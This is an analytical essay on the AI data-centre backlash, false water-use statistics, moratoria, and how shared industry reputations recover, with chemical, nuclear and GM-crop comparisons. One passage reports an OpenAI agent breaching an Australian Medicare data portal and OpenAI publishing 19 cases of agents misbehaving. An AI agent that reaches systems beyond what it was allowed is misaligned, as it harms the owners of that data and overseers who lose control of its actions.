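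Careless accusations can also become more persuasive over time, and careful ones less, as people forget who made them. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles and attributed them to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first the trustworthy sources changed 23% of minds and the untrustworthy ones 7%. Four weeks later the difference had gone, apparently because the students no longer connected what they had read with who had written it. Later researchers could reproduce the effect only under certain conditions.

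People whose work requires them to keep track of sources, such as judges, regulators and editors, are the most likely to do so, and they are also the ones who find out that an accusation was false. A critic who exaggerates may therefore lose little credibility with the general public but a good deal with the few people who could act on a stronger charge, as Greenpeace did with the broadcasters.

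## Has weak criticism of AI crowded out stronger criticism?

Some of the people most worried about AI are especially annoyed by false claims about it. They fear that a public preoccupied with AI's water use will give less attention to larger dangers. Other critics think anger over water and electricity has brought them an audience they never reached with better arguments.

### Masley's case that it has

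Andy Masley, who found the error in *Empire of AI*, defends data centres but fears that future AI systems could entrench a dictatorship, pursue goals of their own or help people build weapons. Work on preventing such outcomes is called AI safety. Masley belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People often ask him why he corrects false statistics that turn the public against AI companies. He answers in an essay that he calls far more speculative than his usual writing.

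He worries that anyone who notices that many people hate AI because of rumours on social media may assume that warnings about advanced AI are based on rumours too. He remembers a panellist asking whether effective altruists were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon". The question stung because he had been worrying about AI since 2016.

Masley argues that false statistics also support the belief that AI is useless. Someone who thinks each prompt wastes a shocking amount of water will find it hard to believe that the prompt does anything impressive. If they therefore refuse to try a chatbot, they never see how quickly the models improve, and Masley considers that improvement the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously. In *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk (2026) describes a more extreme view he has come across, that AI can't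 destroy jobs or endanger humanity because the water will run out first.

In people who hold that view, a false claim has displaced a more serious worry. But Masley and Mounk are describing conversations, and the survey evidence gives them little support. In the Annenberg poll, people who never use AI were much more likely than frequent users to expect it to harm the country. Avoiding AI doesn't seem to make people complacent about it, although they may fear different harms from the ones Masley has in mind.

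Critics on the left make a similar complaint about different subjects. In *Data Center Derangement Syndrome*, Coffin describes posting a chart that compared AI's water use with that of other products. Hundreds of people replied, mostly to say that the 2023 figure was out of date, though it was a projection for 2027. He thinks such arguments hide the question of who owns data centres and make it harder to fix specific problems such as ageing pipes and careless permitting.

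In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) accept many of the local complaints but suspect that AI companies are happy to fight over data centers because the fight distracts people from the companies' growing wealth and political influence. Their priorities differ from Masley's. They regard much of the talk about superintelligence as marketing that makes the products sound powerful, and they want campaigners to reject it.

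Each of these writers thinks the public is neglecting the criticism he cares about most. If people stopped talking about AI's water use, they might turn to job losses or billionaires instead, and AI safety might get no more attention than it does now.

### How much a moratorium slows AI

Masley would mind the backlash less if it slowed the most dangerous work, but he thinks it hardly does. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, that a one-year state ban on data centres would probably delay AI progress by about five to ten hours. The estimate assumes that companies would not build the blocked centres elsewhere. Masley finds that unrealistic, so he expects an even shorter delay.

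The number is Narayanan's, but Masley gives only the result, without the calculation, the state or the measure of progress behind it. A simple model shows what it implies. Suppose that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year and that progress depends on nothing else. A ban that removes a share *f* of that capacity then causes

delay in years = log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))

A delay of five to ten hours implies that the state would have held about 0.04% to 0.08% of the world's capacity. If it would have held 1%, the delay would be about five days. The estimate is plausible for a state that attracts few data centres, but it looks low for Virginia or Texas, where the delay could run to weeks, unless Narayanan assumed that progress depends largely on other things, such as better training methods.

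Masley says AI companies train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from angry neighbours, and that as far as he knows no local campaign has blocked one. Bans on other data centres mainly affect inference, making AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users without stopping the training that worries him.

Local opponents blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. But Schneier and Sanders write that campaigns do best against early, speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead. When officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000 people, rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them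 build.

Opponents of data center moratoria disagree about their effect. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* argues that a state's control over the technology is largely an illusion, because another state will build what the first one refuses. ITIF's *New York's Data Center Moratorium Risks Slowing America's AI Future* (2026) warns of real damage. Both could be right if one state's ban does little on its own but many states copy it.

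### Moratoria in place of rules on models

Masley imagines two election candidates, one who wants heavy regulation of AI models to prevent a catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centres. He worries that voters will see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who has passed a moratorium, or merely called for one, can then claim to have done something about AI, and people may think a second law to regulate models is unnecessary.

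New York offers an early test because it was the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, for up to a year, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* says officials will use the time to work out how to measure the centres' electricity and water demand and their effects on the surrounding area. That work would not make AI models safer, but Hochul had already signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

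One state's experience can't settle the question, and New York might still find it harder to pass its next law on AI models. But Masley names no politician who backed a moratorium and then dropped a bill on models.

The best-known federal proposal uses a moratorium to demand rules. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt the building of AI data centres, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a matching one in June with nine cosponsors. Debate Arguments, a Substack newsletter, points out that the halt has no end date and would last until Congress passed safeguards and expressly lifted it. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) says the safeguards would cover matters from civil rights to consumer protection. When Sanders announced the plan, he called AI the most profound technological revolution in world history, so he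 was not claiming that it is useless.

Most data centre moratoria are local, and the towns that impose them could not have regulated AI models instead. According to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*, AI's opponents may not be able to stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude model, but they can speak at a council meeting.

Federal policy could push critics further in that direction. In spring 2026 the White House proposed to override state laws that limit AI development, while leaving states in control of zoning. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) supports the proposal. If Congress adopted it, state legislators who wanted to restrain AI companies could still use zoning to obstruct their buildings but could do much less about their models. Moratoria would then replace rules because of federal law rather than false statistics.

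Some people who want stronger rules agree with Masley that moratoria are a mistake. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls them a "massive strategic blunder for the Left" and argues that they would probably concentrate wealth further.

### Answering the weakest charge

A false claim gives its target something easy to refute. At an event in India in February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the concern about water "totally fake", CNBC reported. He was right to reject the claim that each ChatGPT query takes 17 gallons of water, but wrong to suggest that data centres no longer use evaporative cooling, since many still do. In the same answer, though, he conceded a stronger criticism, saying that people could fairly worry about AI's total energy use.

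Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, is a clearer example of a defender who passes over the best objections. His essay describes a British study of which messages alarm people about AI. It found that warnings of human extinction had largely failed, warnings about warfare and the environment worked better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children made people want to act. Ng responds that data centres are very efficient for the work they do, and that companies that overhired during the pandemic have blamed AI for layoffs it did not cause. He says only that warfare alarms him and that children's welfare matters to him as a father. He doesn't discuss any case in which a child was harmed.

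Ng also treats his opponents as a single group, "the anti-AI coalition", which he says switches between arguments in search of one that works. He says he considers whether the coalition's position is consistent as well as whether each argument has merit. This is close to what Masley fears, because someone who reasons this way will trust a sound objection less if somebody else has made a foolish one. But false claims about water probably didn't form Ng's opinion. In 2015, years before anyone estimated AI's water use in bottles, he was already comparing fears of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

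The study he cites suggests another reason why warnings of catastrophe have had little success. They may persuade few people even when researchers test them separately, in which case weaker arguments need not have crowded them out.

Readers can notice when a defender of AI answers only a weak criticism. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith's economics blog, one reader complained that a post in praise of AI "hides behind the water thing" to avoid discussing anything else. Another accepted the correction about AI's water use but asked about slop and deepfakes. Others brought up copyright, unreliable answers and the companies' motives. Smith replied that he had linked to his many posts about jobs, agreed that electricity use was a major issue, and said he would write later about democracy, society and war, where he thinks the worst dangers lie. Refuting the water claim did not make these readers forget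 their other objections, though people who comment on an economics blog are probably more attentive than most.

### The case that it has not

Mike Caulfield, a misinformation researcher, agrees with Masley that most opponents of data centres really do object to data centres, and he thinks this helps them. *Note on Masley's "I think the data center backlash"* (Caulfield, 2026) lists the stories that campaigners can tell about one building: it took farmland, it went to a poor neighbourhood, or the town should have had a factory or cheap housing instead. Caulfield applies the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that people who want to win a fight should make it part of other people's fights. A campaign that accepted only people with carefully checked reasons would be much smaller.

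Some politicians combine complaints about AI. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, accused the industry of raising energy bills "just so some chatbot can corrupt some 13 year old kid", according to Energy Central's *New York lawmakers propose a 3-year pause on new data centers*. A listener who cares only about her electricity bill hears about child safety as well. DeSantis used the alleged harm to children to make the higher bills sound worse, though combining the two complaints might also dilute them.

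Anger over data centres has also made AI an election issue. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash* that a leaked memo in August 2026 showed Republicans in Ohio worrying that this anger would lose them votes. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call the backlash a crucial element in the Democrats' victories that November.

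Several campaigns have since moved from opposing data centres to opposing AI itself. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published by an environmental non-profit nine days after the vote, introduces a proposed Limits to AI Act. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger goes further and says that voters want a pause on AI, which he would bring about by controlling chips. Krueger is an AI researcher who founded Evitable, a group that campaigns on AI's dangers, so he too attributes to the public a concern he already held. Few opponents of data centres mention AI when Gallup asks for their reasons. But the pause he hopes for doesn't require them to agree with him yet, because a government that bans one thing to restrain AI may find it easier to ban another.

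Groups that spread weak claims about AI sometimes also promote stronger ones, such as the demand for federal rules. In October 2026 Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, told a "People's AI Assembly" that he wanted a wider state moratorium on data centers and complained of a "complete abdication of federal law" on AI. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium* that one of the hosts was More Perfect Union, the media group whose videos about water Masley considers deceptive.

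Companies would have earned much of this distrust even if critics had never used false statistics. The journalist Brian Merchant points to the dislike of Flock's surveillance cameras and Meta's AI glasses, which has nothing to do with cooling water. A grand jury refused to indict a man whom a camera had caught destroying Flock equipment. Merchant (2026), in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, says that AI executives sounded sorry after protests in the spring and then changed almost nothing. When new polls in August showed opposition still rising, many people in the industry dismissed the movement as a "psy-op" paid for by China, an accusation that did not depend on critics getting a number about water wrong.

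In *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, Diehl blames the backlash on the industry's grand promises, its use of creative work without consent, and a decade of disappointments such as cryptocurrency and the metaverse. He also warns that critics who deny AI has any use make the rest of their case less credible. His essay illustrates the problem, because his own doubts about what AI could do have not held up well.

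In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose sharply while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed. The surveys therefore give no sign that anger about data centres drew attention away from other worries about AI or added to them. But they were only about four months apart, and one general question can't show what kind of harm people had in mind.

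### Whether to correct an ally

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who left his job to work on preventing pandemics, fears that AI will make it easier to create a deadly virus or run a police state. But he finds several common objections to AI unconvincing, including those about energy, water and art. When he hears somebody make one, he is torn about how to respond. They both want AI to develop more slowly, and political movements generally succeed by accepting people with very different values. But he thinks exaggerated fears have done serious harm before, by stopping people from building homes and nuclear power stations and growing genetically modified crops.

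For now Kaufman still objects to arguments he thinks are wrong, while trying to say more about where he and the other person agree. One reader suggested that he had better uses for his time than arguing with people who already want the same outcome. That is sensible advice if the only question is whether AI should go faster or slower, but poor advice once people must choose a policy, because people worried about the water supply need different laws from people worried about an engineered virus.

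Masley would welcome people who came to the subject through false statistics and explain the mistake to them, but he would not use the statistics to recruit anyone. He thinks a movement whose warnings sound so strange must be careful about simple facts, and he knows of no AI safety group that promotes the false figures. The Austrian experiment on climate activists suggests that a public correction can also win support.

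Good objections are hard to tell from bad ones, and even a critic who corrects his allies can misjudge them. Kaufman dismisses the complaint about art because earlier technologies left the world with more artists than before. That may be true over a century, but studies of freelance sites have found losses among people who sell images now.

### Three objections with good evidence

If false claims had discredited AI's critics in general, people should have disbelieved well-founded objections too. Three recent cases can show whether people took such objections seriously while false claims were circulating, but not whether the false claims helped the objections, hurt them or made no difference. Famous cases also tend to understate the problem, because objections that everyone ignored are harder to find.

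The lawsuits over children's deaths drew the strongest response. In October 2024, a month after the *Washington Post* published its figure for the water used to write an email with AI, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of talking to one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead. That August the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. Within weeks Garcia and Raine's father had testified to a Senate subcommittee, and the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

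Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. The lawsuits may not have caused it, but officials were still paying attention. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In court, Character.AI had argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech, and OpenAI had argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. Neither defence depends on other critics having been wrong. A judge will also read a parent's record of her child's conversations, which is easy to distinguish from an anonymous post about water.

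In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He might have been less severe if the agent had entered a private company's files or if OpenAI had told him sooner. Information Age reported in November that Australia was planning tougher rules. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, and it hardly matters whether the public believes a company's critics when the company reports its own failures.

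Bills on advanced models have had a more mixed reception. California and New York both passed laws in 2025, but in October 2026 the main federal bill was still before Congress. That month Politico published a draft that Anthropic had circulated privately. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the existing bill and would override some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite the part about the states, according to The Next Web. Ng's essay is the clearest example of citing critics' exaggerations to argue against rules on models, since he moves from "propaganda" about data centres and layoffs to support for overriding state laws. Even so, the industry seems to take such rules seriously. Masley thinks AI companies spend little answering the data-centre backlash, and infers that it doesn't worry them much. By contrast, Schneier and Sanders report that political committees linked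 to OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions on a single New York primary, on opposite sides of the argument about AI safety.

A false claim seems more likely to crowd out a true one when both are about the same thing. Someone who believes that Meta's cooling dried up the Morrises' taps may ask companies to use less cooling water, which would not protect a well from silt stirred up by construction. Similarly, a council that asks only about a data centre's annual water use may get a low, truthful figure and never ask about peak demand.

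## Why is an industry's bad reputation hard to repair?

A company can fix its own faults, but part of its reputation depends on what its competitors do. If one developer hides its name from a town, residents may distrust the next developer before it has said anything. The chemical industry had this problem badly in the 1980s. Researchers have closely studied its famous attempt to solve it, partly because American chemical plants have to publish their emissions.

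### A reputation that rivals share

When outsiders can't tell competing firms apart, the firms share a reputation, which management researchers call a reputation commons. The term is an analogy to a common pasture, where each herder gets the whole benefit of grazing an extra cow but bears only part of the damage, so the herders together ruin the grass.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives examples of how companies in an industry share a reputation. News of contaminated spinach hurt sales of every company's salads. Protesters singled out Nike and Starbucks over working conditions at their suppliers, though conditions were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers and sometimes better. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares fell by more than the recalling company's. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, an executive at Amoco, a rival oil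 company, complained of having to "live with the sins of our brothers".

When firms share a reputation, each has a reason to let the others improve it, which economists call free riding. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and any one of them could spend $20 million on safety that would improve the industry's reputation enough to be worth $5 million to each firm. The industry would gain $50 million, but the firm that paid would get back only $5 million, so it doesn't spend the money. If all ten paid, each would spend $20 million and get back $50 million.

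A trade association can try to get all ten firms to pay by setting rules for its members. But Jennifer Nash points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits without joining. She also finds that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people already distrust or consider dangerous. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the risk that the worst firms will join to hide among better ones (adverse selection) and the risk that firms will stop trying once they have joined (moral hazard).

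### What Bhopal did to other chemical firms

On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people in the deadliest industrial accident on record. Americans' opinion of chemical companies was already worsening. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

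In 1989 the chemical industry's American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes cover pollution, plant safety, transport and dealings with neighbours. They specify what firms must set up but not what results they must achieve, so a company promises to keep reducing its waste without saying by how much.

Barnett and King measured whether the programme protected firms from each other's accidents. They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions and leaks involving 735 companies with chemical operations in the United States, and found 359 possible accidents. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme, and dropped accidents that had missing details, injured nobody or coincided with other company news, which left 92 for the study.

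For each accident they did an event study, which compares a share's price after some event with the price one would have expected without it. They used roughly a year of earlier trading to work out how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market, and then calculated for each day

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

where *a* and *b* describe the share's usual behaviour. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, a share should rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. If it rises only 0.2%, its abnormal return is −1%. Barnett and King added up these daily figures to the fifth day after the accident, for every chemical company except the one responsible.

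| Period | Loss to other firms in the same line of business after an average accident |
|---|---|
| 1980–84, before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| 1985–89, between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| 1990–2000, under Responsible Care | Negligible |

In the middle period, a typical accident would have cost a rival company worth $5 billion about $55 million, or 1.1% of its value. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole two decades, so for a few years rivals typically lost about as large a share of their value as companies usually lost from their own accidents.

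The evidence for the rise after Bhopal is limited, and the 0.3% is a rough figure, because only 4% of the price observations come from before the disaster, which implies about four accidents. Far more data support the fall after 1989. Barnett and King tested whether that fall reflected fading memories of Bhopal and found no sign that it did. They also found that the fall came from accidents at member firms, which no longer hurt the rest of the industry as much, as one would expect if the programme was responsible.

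Companies outside the programme got this protection without joining. When an accident happened somewhere in the industry, their shares held up as well as those of members. Large chemical companies joined anyway, perhaps because they had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that improving it was worthwhile even if others contributed nothing. They may also have gained a benefit that non-members did not. In *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush*, Barnett (2007) found that chemical shares became more volatile after Bhopal, and that under Responsible Care they became less volatile for members but not for non-members.

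Barnett and King think openness explains the results. Members gave thousands of plant tours, told local officials about the risks and helped each other respond to emergencies, so outsiders learned less from an accident. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much any company communicated. Share prices also can't show whether the public had forgiven the industry, because they reflect what investors expected an accident to cost in lawsuits, lost sales or new regulations.

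### Did the members behave better?

A programme could protect an industry's reputation without improving anything else. King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions of 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined the Responsible Care programme started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so the results are only weak evidence that membership made firms worse. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the results do not support the idea that membership made firms cleaner.

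One objection is that firms chose whether to join, and those that found it hard to cut pollution might have joined to get advice, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this by predicting whether a company would join from facts about its other plants, since pressure on a plant in New Jersey shouldn't directly change emissions at one in Louisiana. Across 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. An earlier working-paper version found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only under some assumptions. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version found a reduction.

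The same two economists found nearly the opposite for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Using a different statistical method, they estimated a smaller but still real reduction of 0.66 accidents. Responsible Care was therefore more than a publicity campaign. Its members seem to have become better at preventing the kind of failure that gets into newspapers and hurts every firm's shares, but not at reducing steady emissions, which seldom do either.

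The association had little power to make members do more. When King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a company for breaking the codes, and a member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms graded their own progress. The association later required members to be certified by outside inspectors, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no significant effect on accidents.

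American nuclear companies set up a stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. The institute inspects its members' plants and can turn to a government regulator with the power to close them. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs this kind of backing from informed outsiders. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and they competed less, so its success may be hard to copy.

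### How people decide whom to blame

The best-known account of how one company's reputation suffers and recovers is situational crisis communication theory, which the communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs began to develop in 1995. It starts from the observation that people look for causes when something bad and unexpected happens. If they decide the company could have prevented it, they get angry, buy less from the company and speak badly of it to others. The more responsible they think the company is, the more it has to do for the victims to regain people's good opinion.

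Coombs and his colleague Sherry Holladay asked people how much they would blame a company for various events and sorted the events into three groups. For each group, the table gives examples from Coombs's *Crisis Management and Communications* and the reply the theory recommends.

| Group | Examples | Blame | Recommended reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, false rumour, product tampering | Little | Safety information and sympathy; denial if the story is false |
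| Accident | Equipment failure, a claim that the company acts improperly | Some | The same, plus an explanation of why it could not control events or why the harm is limited |
| Preventable | Human error, lawbreaking | A great deal | Compensation and a full apology |

Whatever the type of crisis, Coombs wants companies to tell people how to stay safe before trying to protect their reputation. He also advises against apologising for everything. A full apology after an equipment failure costs more than an explanation and does no more for the company's reputation. It can also make people think the failure was worse than they first thought.

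A company with a bad record has to treat each crisis as if it were one category more serious. In an experiment published in 2001, Coombs and Holladay found that people judged a company more harshly after a new crisis if they knew it had treated others badly. They called this the Velcro effect. But a good record left a company no better off than no known record. In later experiments, a good reputation did give some protection, but only to companies that people had thought very highly of. Other researchers have also found that people blame a company more for an event if it has had a similar one before.

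Reputation therefore seems easier to lose than to build up as a reserve. *Corporations with strong reputations don't recover as quickly from PR crises* (University of Kansas, 2018) describes a study of a handful of companies that had good reputations before a crisis. About half never regained their earlier standing, and the others took about two years on average. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it doesn't support the idea that well-liked companies recover quickly.

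Johnson & Johnson, the standard counterexample, recovered with two advantages that an already disliked industry lacks when it faces complaints about its own decisions. The company had a good name to start with, and it was itself a victim when somebody put cyanide in its Tylenol painkillers in 1982 and killed seven people in the Chicago area. It recalled the product and brought it back in tamper-resistant packaging, and UConn Today's *When Navigating a Timeline Full of Crises* credits its openness with earning trust that has lasted for decades.

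Coombs says in Emerald Publishing's interview *Crisis communication* that companies with bad reputations benefit less from announcing a crisis before a journalist does, though they still benefit. Researchers call this stealing thunder, and in many experiments it reduces the harm a crisis does. In one of them, it protected the company so well that the wording of the company's reply made no difference.

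Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people read about one company and one event, then answer questions straight away. It is less informative about a long-running argument with a whole industry, where many complaints are about things the companies did on purpose. But Barnett and King's results suggest that something like the Velcro effect can spread across an industry, because ordinary accidents at other companies cost chemical firms more after Bhopal had damaged the whole industry's reputation.

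### When denial makes things worse

A company that believes it has been wrongly accused will want to deny the charge, but it may later be found at fault. In *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016) told participants about an accusation of management misconduct and the company's response, and then about a formal finding on whether the company was responsible. When a company had denied responsibility and was then found guilty, people were angrier and its reputation fell further. Companies that had promised to put things right fared significantly better than those that had denied the charge or said nothing. Earlier studies had made denial look more effective because they ended before participants learned whether the company was responsible.

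The advice is different for innocent companies. Coombs told Emerald Publishing that denial works when a company can show it had nothing to do with the problem, for example when customers have confused it with another firm. This fits a 2004 experiment by the management researcher Peter Kim and his colleagues. They found that apology repaired trust better when later evidence showed guilt, and denial repaired it better when later evidence showed innocence.

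Some results, however, favour denial. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis found that people trusted a company accused of corruption more after it denied the charge than after it apologised, although the evidence against it was strong. Apologising for corruption means admitting to dishonesty, which may do more damage than admitting to a mistake. Some readers may also have given the company the benefit of the doubt, because strong evidence is less final than a verdict. *Organizational crisis-denial strategy* (2014) studied online reactions to a crisis at Max Havelaar, a fair-trade label, and concluded that denial sometimes succeeds outside the laboratory too.

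When nobody yet knows who is to blame, Coombs recommends that a company express sympathy, wait for the investigation and say what it is doing to prevent a repeat, without denying or apologising. In Newton County, Georgia, Meta instead denied having harmed the Morrises' well. That denial will probably count against the company if the families' lawsuit succeeds, and if Meta wins, few of the people who saw the jar of brown water in Congress are likely to hear about it.

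### What careful conduct is worth

These findings are about what a company should do after something goes wrong. Whether it takes care beforehand depends partly on how well the public can tell careful companies from careless ones, and a simple model shows why.

Suppose the public condemns a careless firm with probability *p* and a careful one with probability *q*, and that condemnation costs a firm *L* in lost sales, cancelled projects and so on. A careless firm should expect to lose *pL* and a careful one *qL*. The value of being careful is the difference,

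(*p* − *q*) × *L*

and a firm that cares only about money will take care if it costs less than that. The table uses a loss of $100 million and a probability of 0.8 that a careless firm will be condemned.

| | Public usually spares careful firms (*q* = 0.2) | Public rarely spares them (*q* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if careless | $80 million | $80 million |
| Expected loss if careful | $20 million | $70 million |
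| Value of being careful | $60 million | $10 million |

A $30 million safety programme is worth buying in the left-hand column but not in the right-hand one. Harsher punishment strengthens the incentive to be careful only in proportion to the gap between *p* and *q*. If both are 0.8, blame doesn't depend on conduct, and the firm gains nothing by being careful, whether condemnation costs $100 million or $10 billion.

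The firm may also spend its money on lobbying instead of safety. Suppose that for $30 million it could hire lobbyists and advertisers who would halve the cost of being condemned, but that it can't afford both this and the safety programme. Lobbying would save a careless firm $40 million whether or not the public spares careful firms. Safety would save it $60 million if the public spares careful firms, but only $10 million if it doesn't. Indiscriminate blame can therefore encourage a company to manage its critics as well as discourage it from fixing its faults.

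Courts, insurers, business customers and employees can tell companies apart better than the public can. Courts look at what a particular company did. When book authors sued Anthropic, for example, the judge faulted the company for its pirated library but not for training its AI on their books. Insurers and business customers can inspect a firm before dealing with it, and skilled staff can leave one they are ashamed of. Being careful also prevents accidents, which are expensive even if nobody hears about them. Firms therefore have reasons to behave well even when public opinion doesn't reward it, and the model covers only part of their incentives. Nobody has measured *p*, *q* or *L* for AI companies, and their executives can only guess at them.

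The model also assumes that each firm acts alone. After Bhopal, most of the public condemned chemical companies regardless of their individual records, which by the model's logic should have discouraged all of them from improving. Instead, they worked together, because none of them could escape the blame alone. An executive at Dow Chemical recalled realising that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from somebody else's accident. Shared blame weakened each firm's own reason to improve, but it also gave them a reason to act together. Their joint effort reduced accidents but, as far as anyone can tell, did not reduce pollution.

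### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Chemical companies had to repair their reputation after a real catastrophe. Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops are more similar to AI because their critics were right about some things and wrong about others. Pollsters have also tracked public opinion on both for decades.

The accident at Three Mile Island frightened the country but released little radiation. American regulators estimated that the two million people nearby received an average dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and may eventually cause thousands of deaths from cancer. Even counting such accidents, nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, mainly because of coal smoke. Opponents who called nuclear power uniquely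 deadly were wrong, although the complaint that it was expensive was accurate. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were seven years late and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

In 1975 a Harris poll found that 63% of Americans wanted to build more nuclear plants and 19% did not. Just after Chernobyl, an ABC News/*Washington Post* poll found 78% opposed. Gallup has asked since 1994 whether people favour using nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide the country's electricity.

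| Year | Favour (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57 | 37 |
| 2001 | 46 | 48 |
| 2010 | 62 | 33 |
| 2016 | 44 | 54 |
| 2025 | 61 | 35 |

American support for nuclear power has not followed the industry's conduct very closely. Between 1980 and 2002, American plants went from producing a little over half of their maximum output to about 90%, a sign of much better management, yet support was lower in 2001 than in 1994. It fell again between 2010 and 2016, although American reactors had no serious accident in those years. The Fukushima meltdowns in Japan happened during that period, but Gallup found 57% in favour both just before them and a year later. Gallup's explanation for the low point in 2016 was that cheap petrol made people worry less about energy. Support has recovered since, as energy prices rose and more people came to see nuclear power as a way to limit climate change.

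A good reputation would not have saved the nuclear industry from its other troubles. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century, many of them before Three Mile Island, because costs had risen and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected. The industry's defenders sometimes overlook these decisions by its most important customers and blame its decline on frightened protesters.

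GM crops have had less success with the public. Farmers began growing them widely in 1996. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that food made from GM crops is less safe than other food. It also found that weeds resistant to the weedkillers used on GM fields had become a major problem for farmers, as some critics had predicted.

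Americans' views on the safety of GM food seem to have changed very little over two decades, despite people eating it throughout that time and a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. In a 2001 ABC News poll, 52% said it was unsafe to eat and 35% said it was safe. In a 2014 Pew survey, the figures were 57% and 37%. When Pew asked again in 2019 and 2020 and let people say that they didn't know enough, a third did, while 38% said unsafe and 27% said safe. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who said unsafe was about 60% in 2001, 61% in 2014 and 58% in the latest survey.

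Europeans were even more hostile. In a 2010 survey for the European Commission, 23% thought their governments should encourage GM food and 61% disagreed. Worry may have faded since. In 2010, two-thirds of Europeans said GM ingredients worried them, but in 2019 only 27% picked them from a list of food concerns. The questions were different, though, and European shops sell so little GM food that people have had little reason to think about it.

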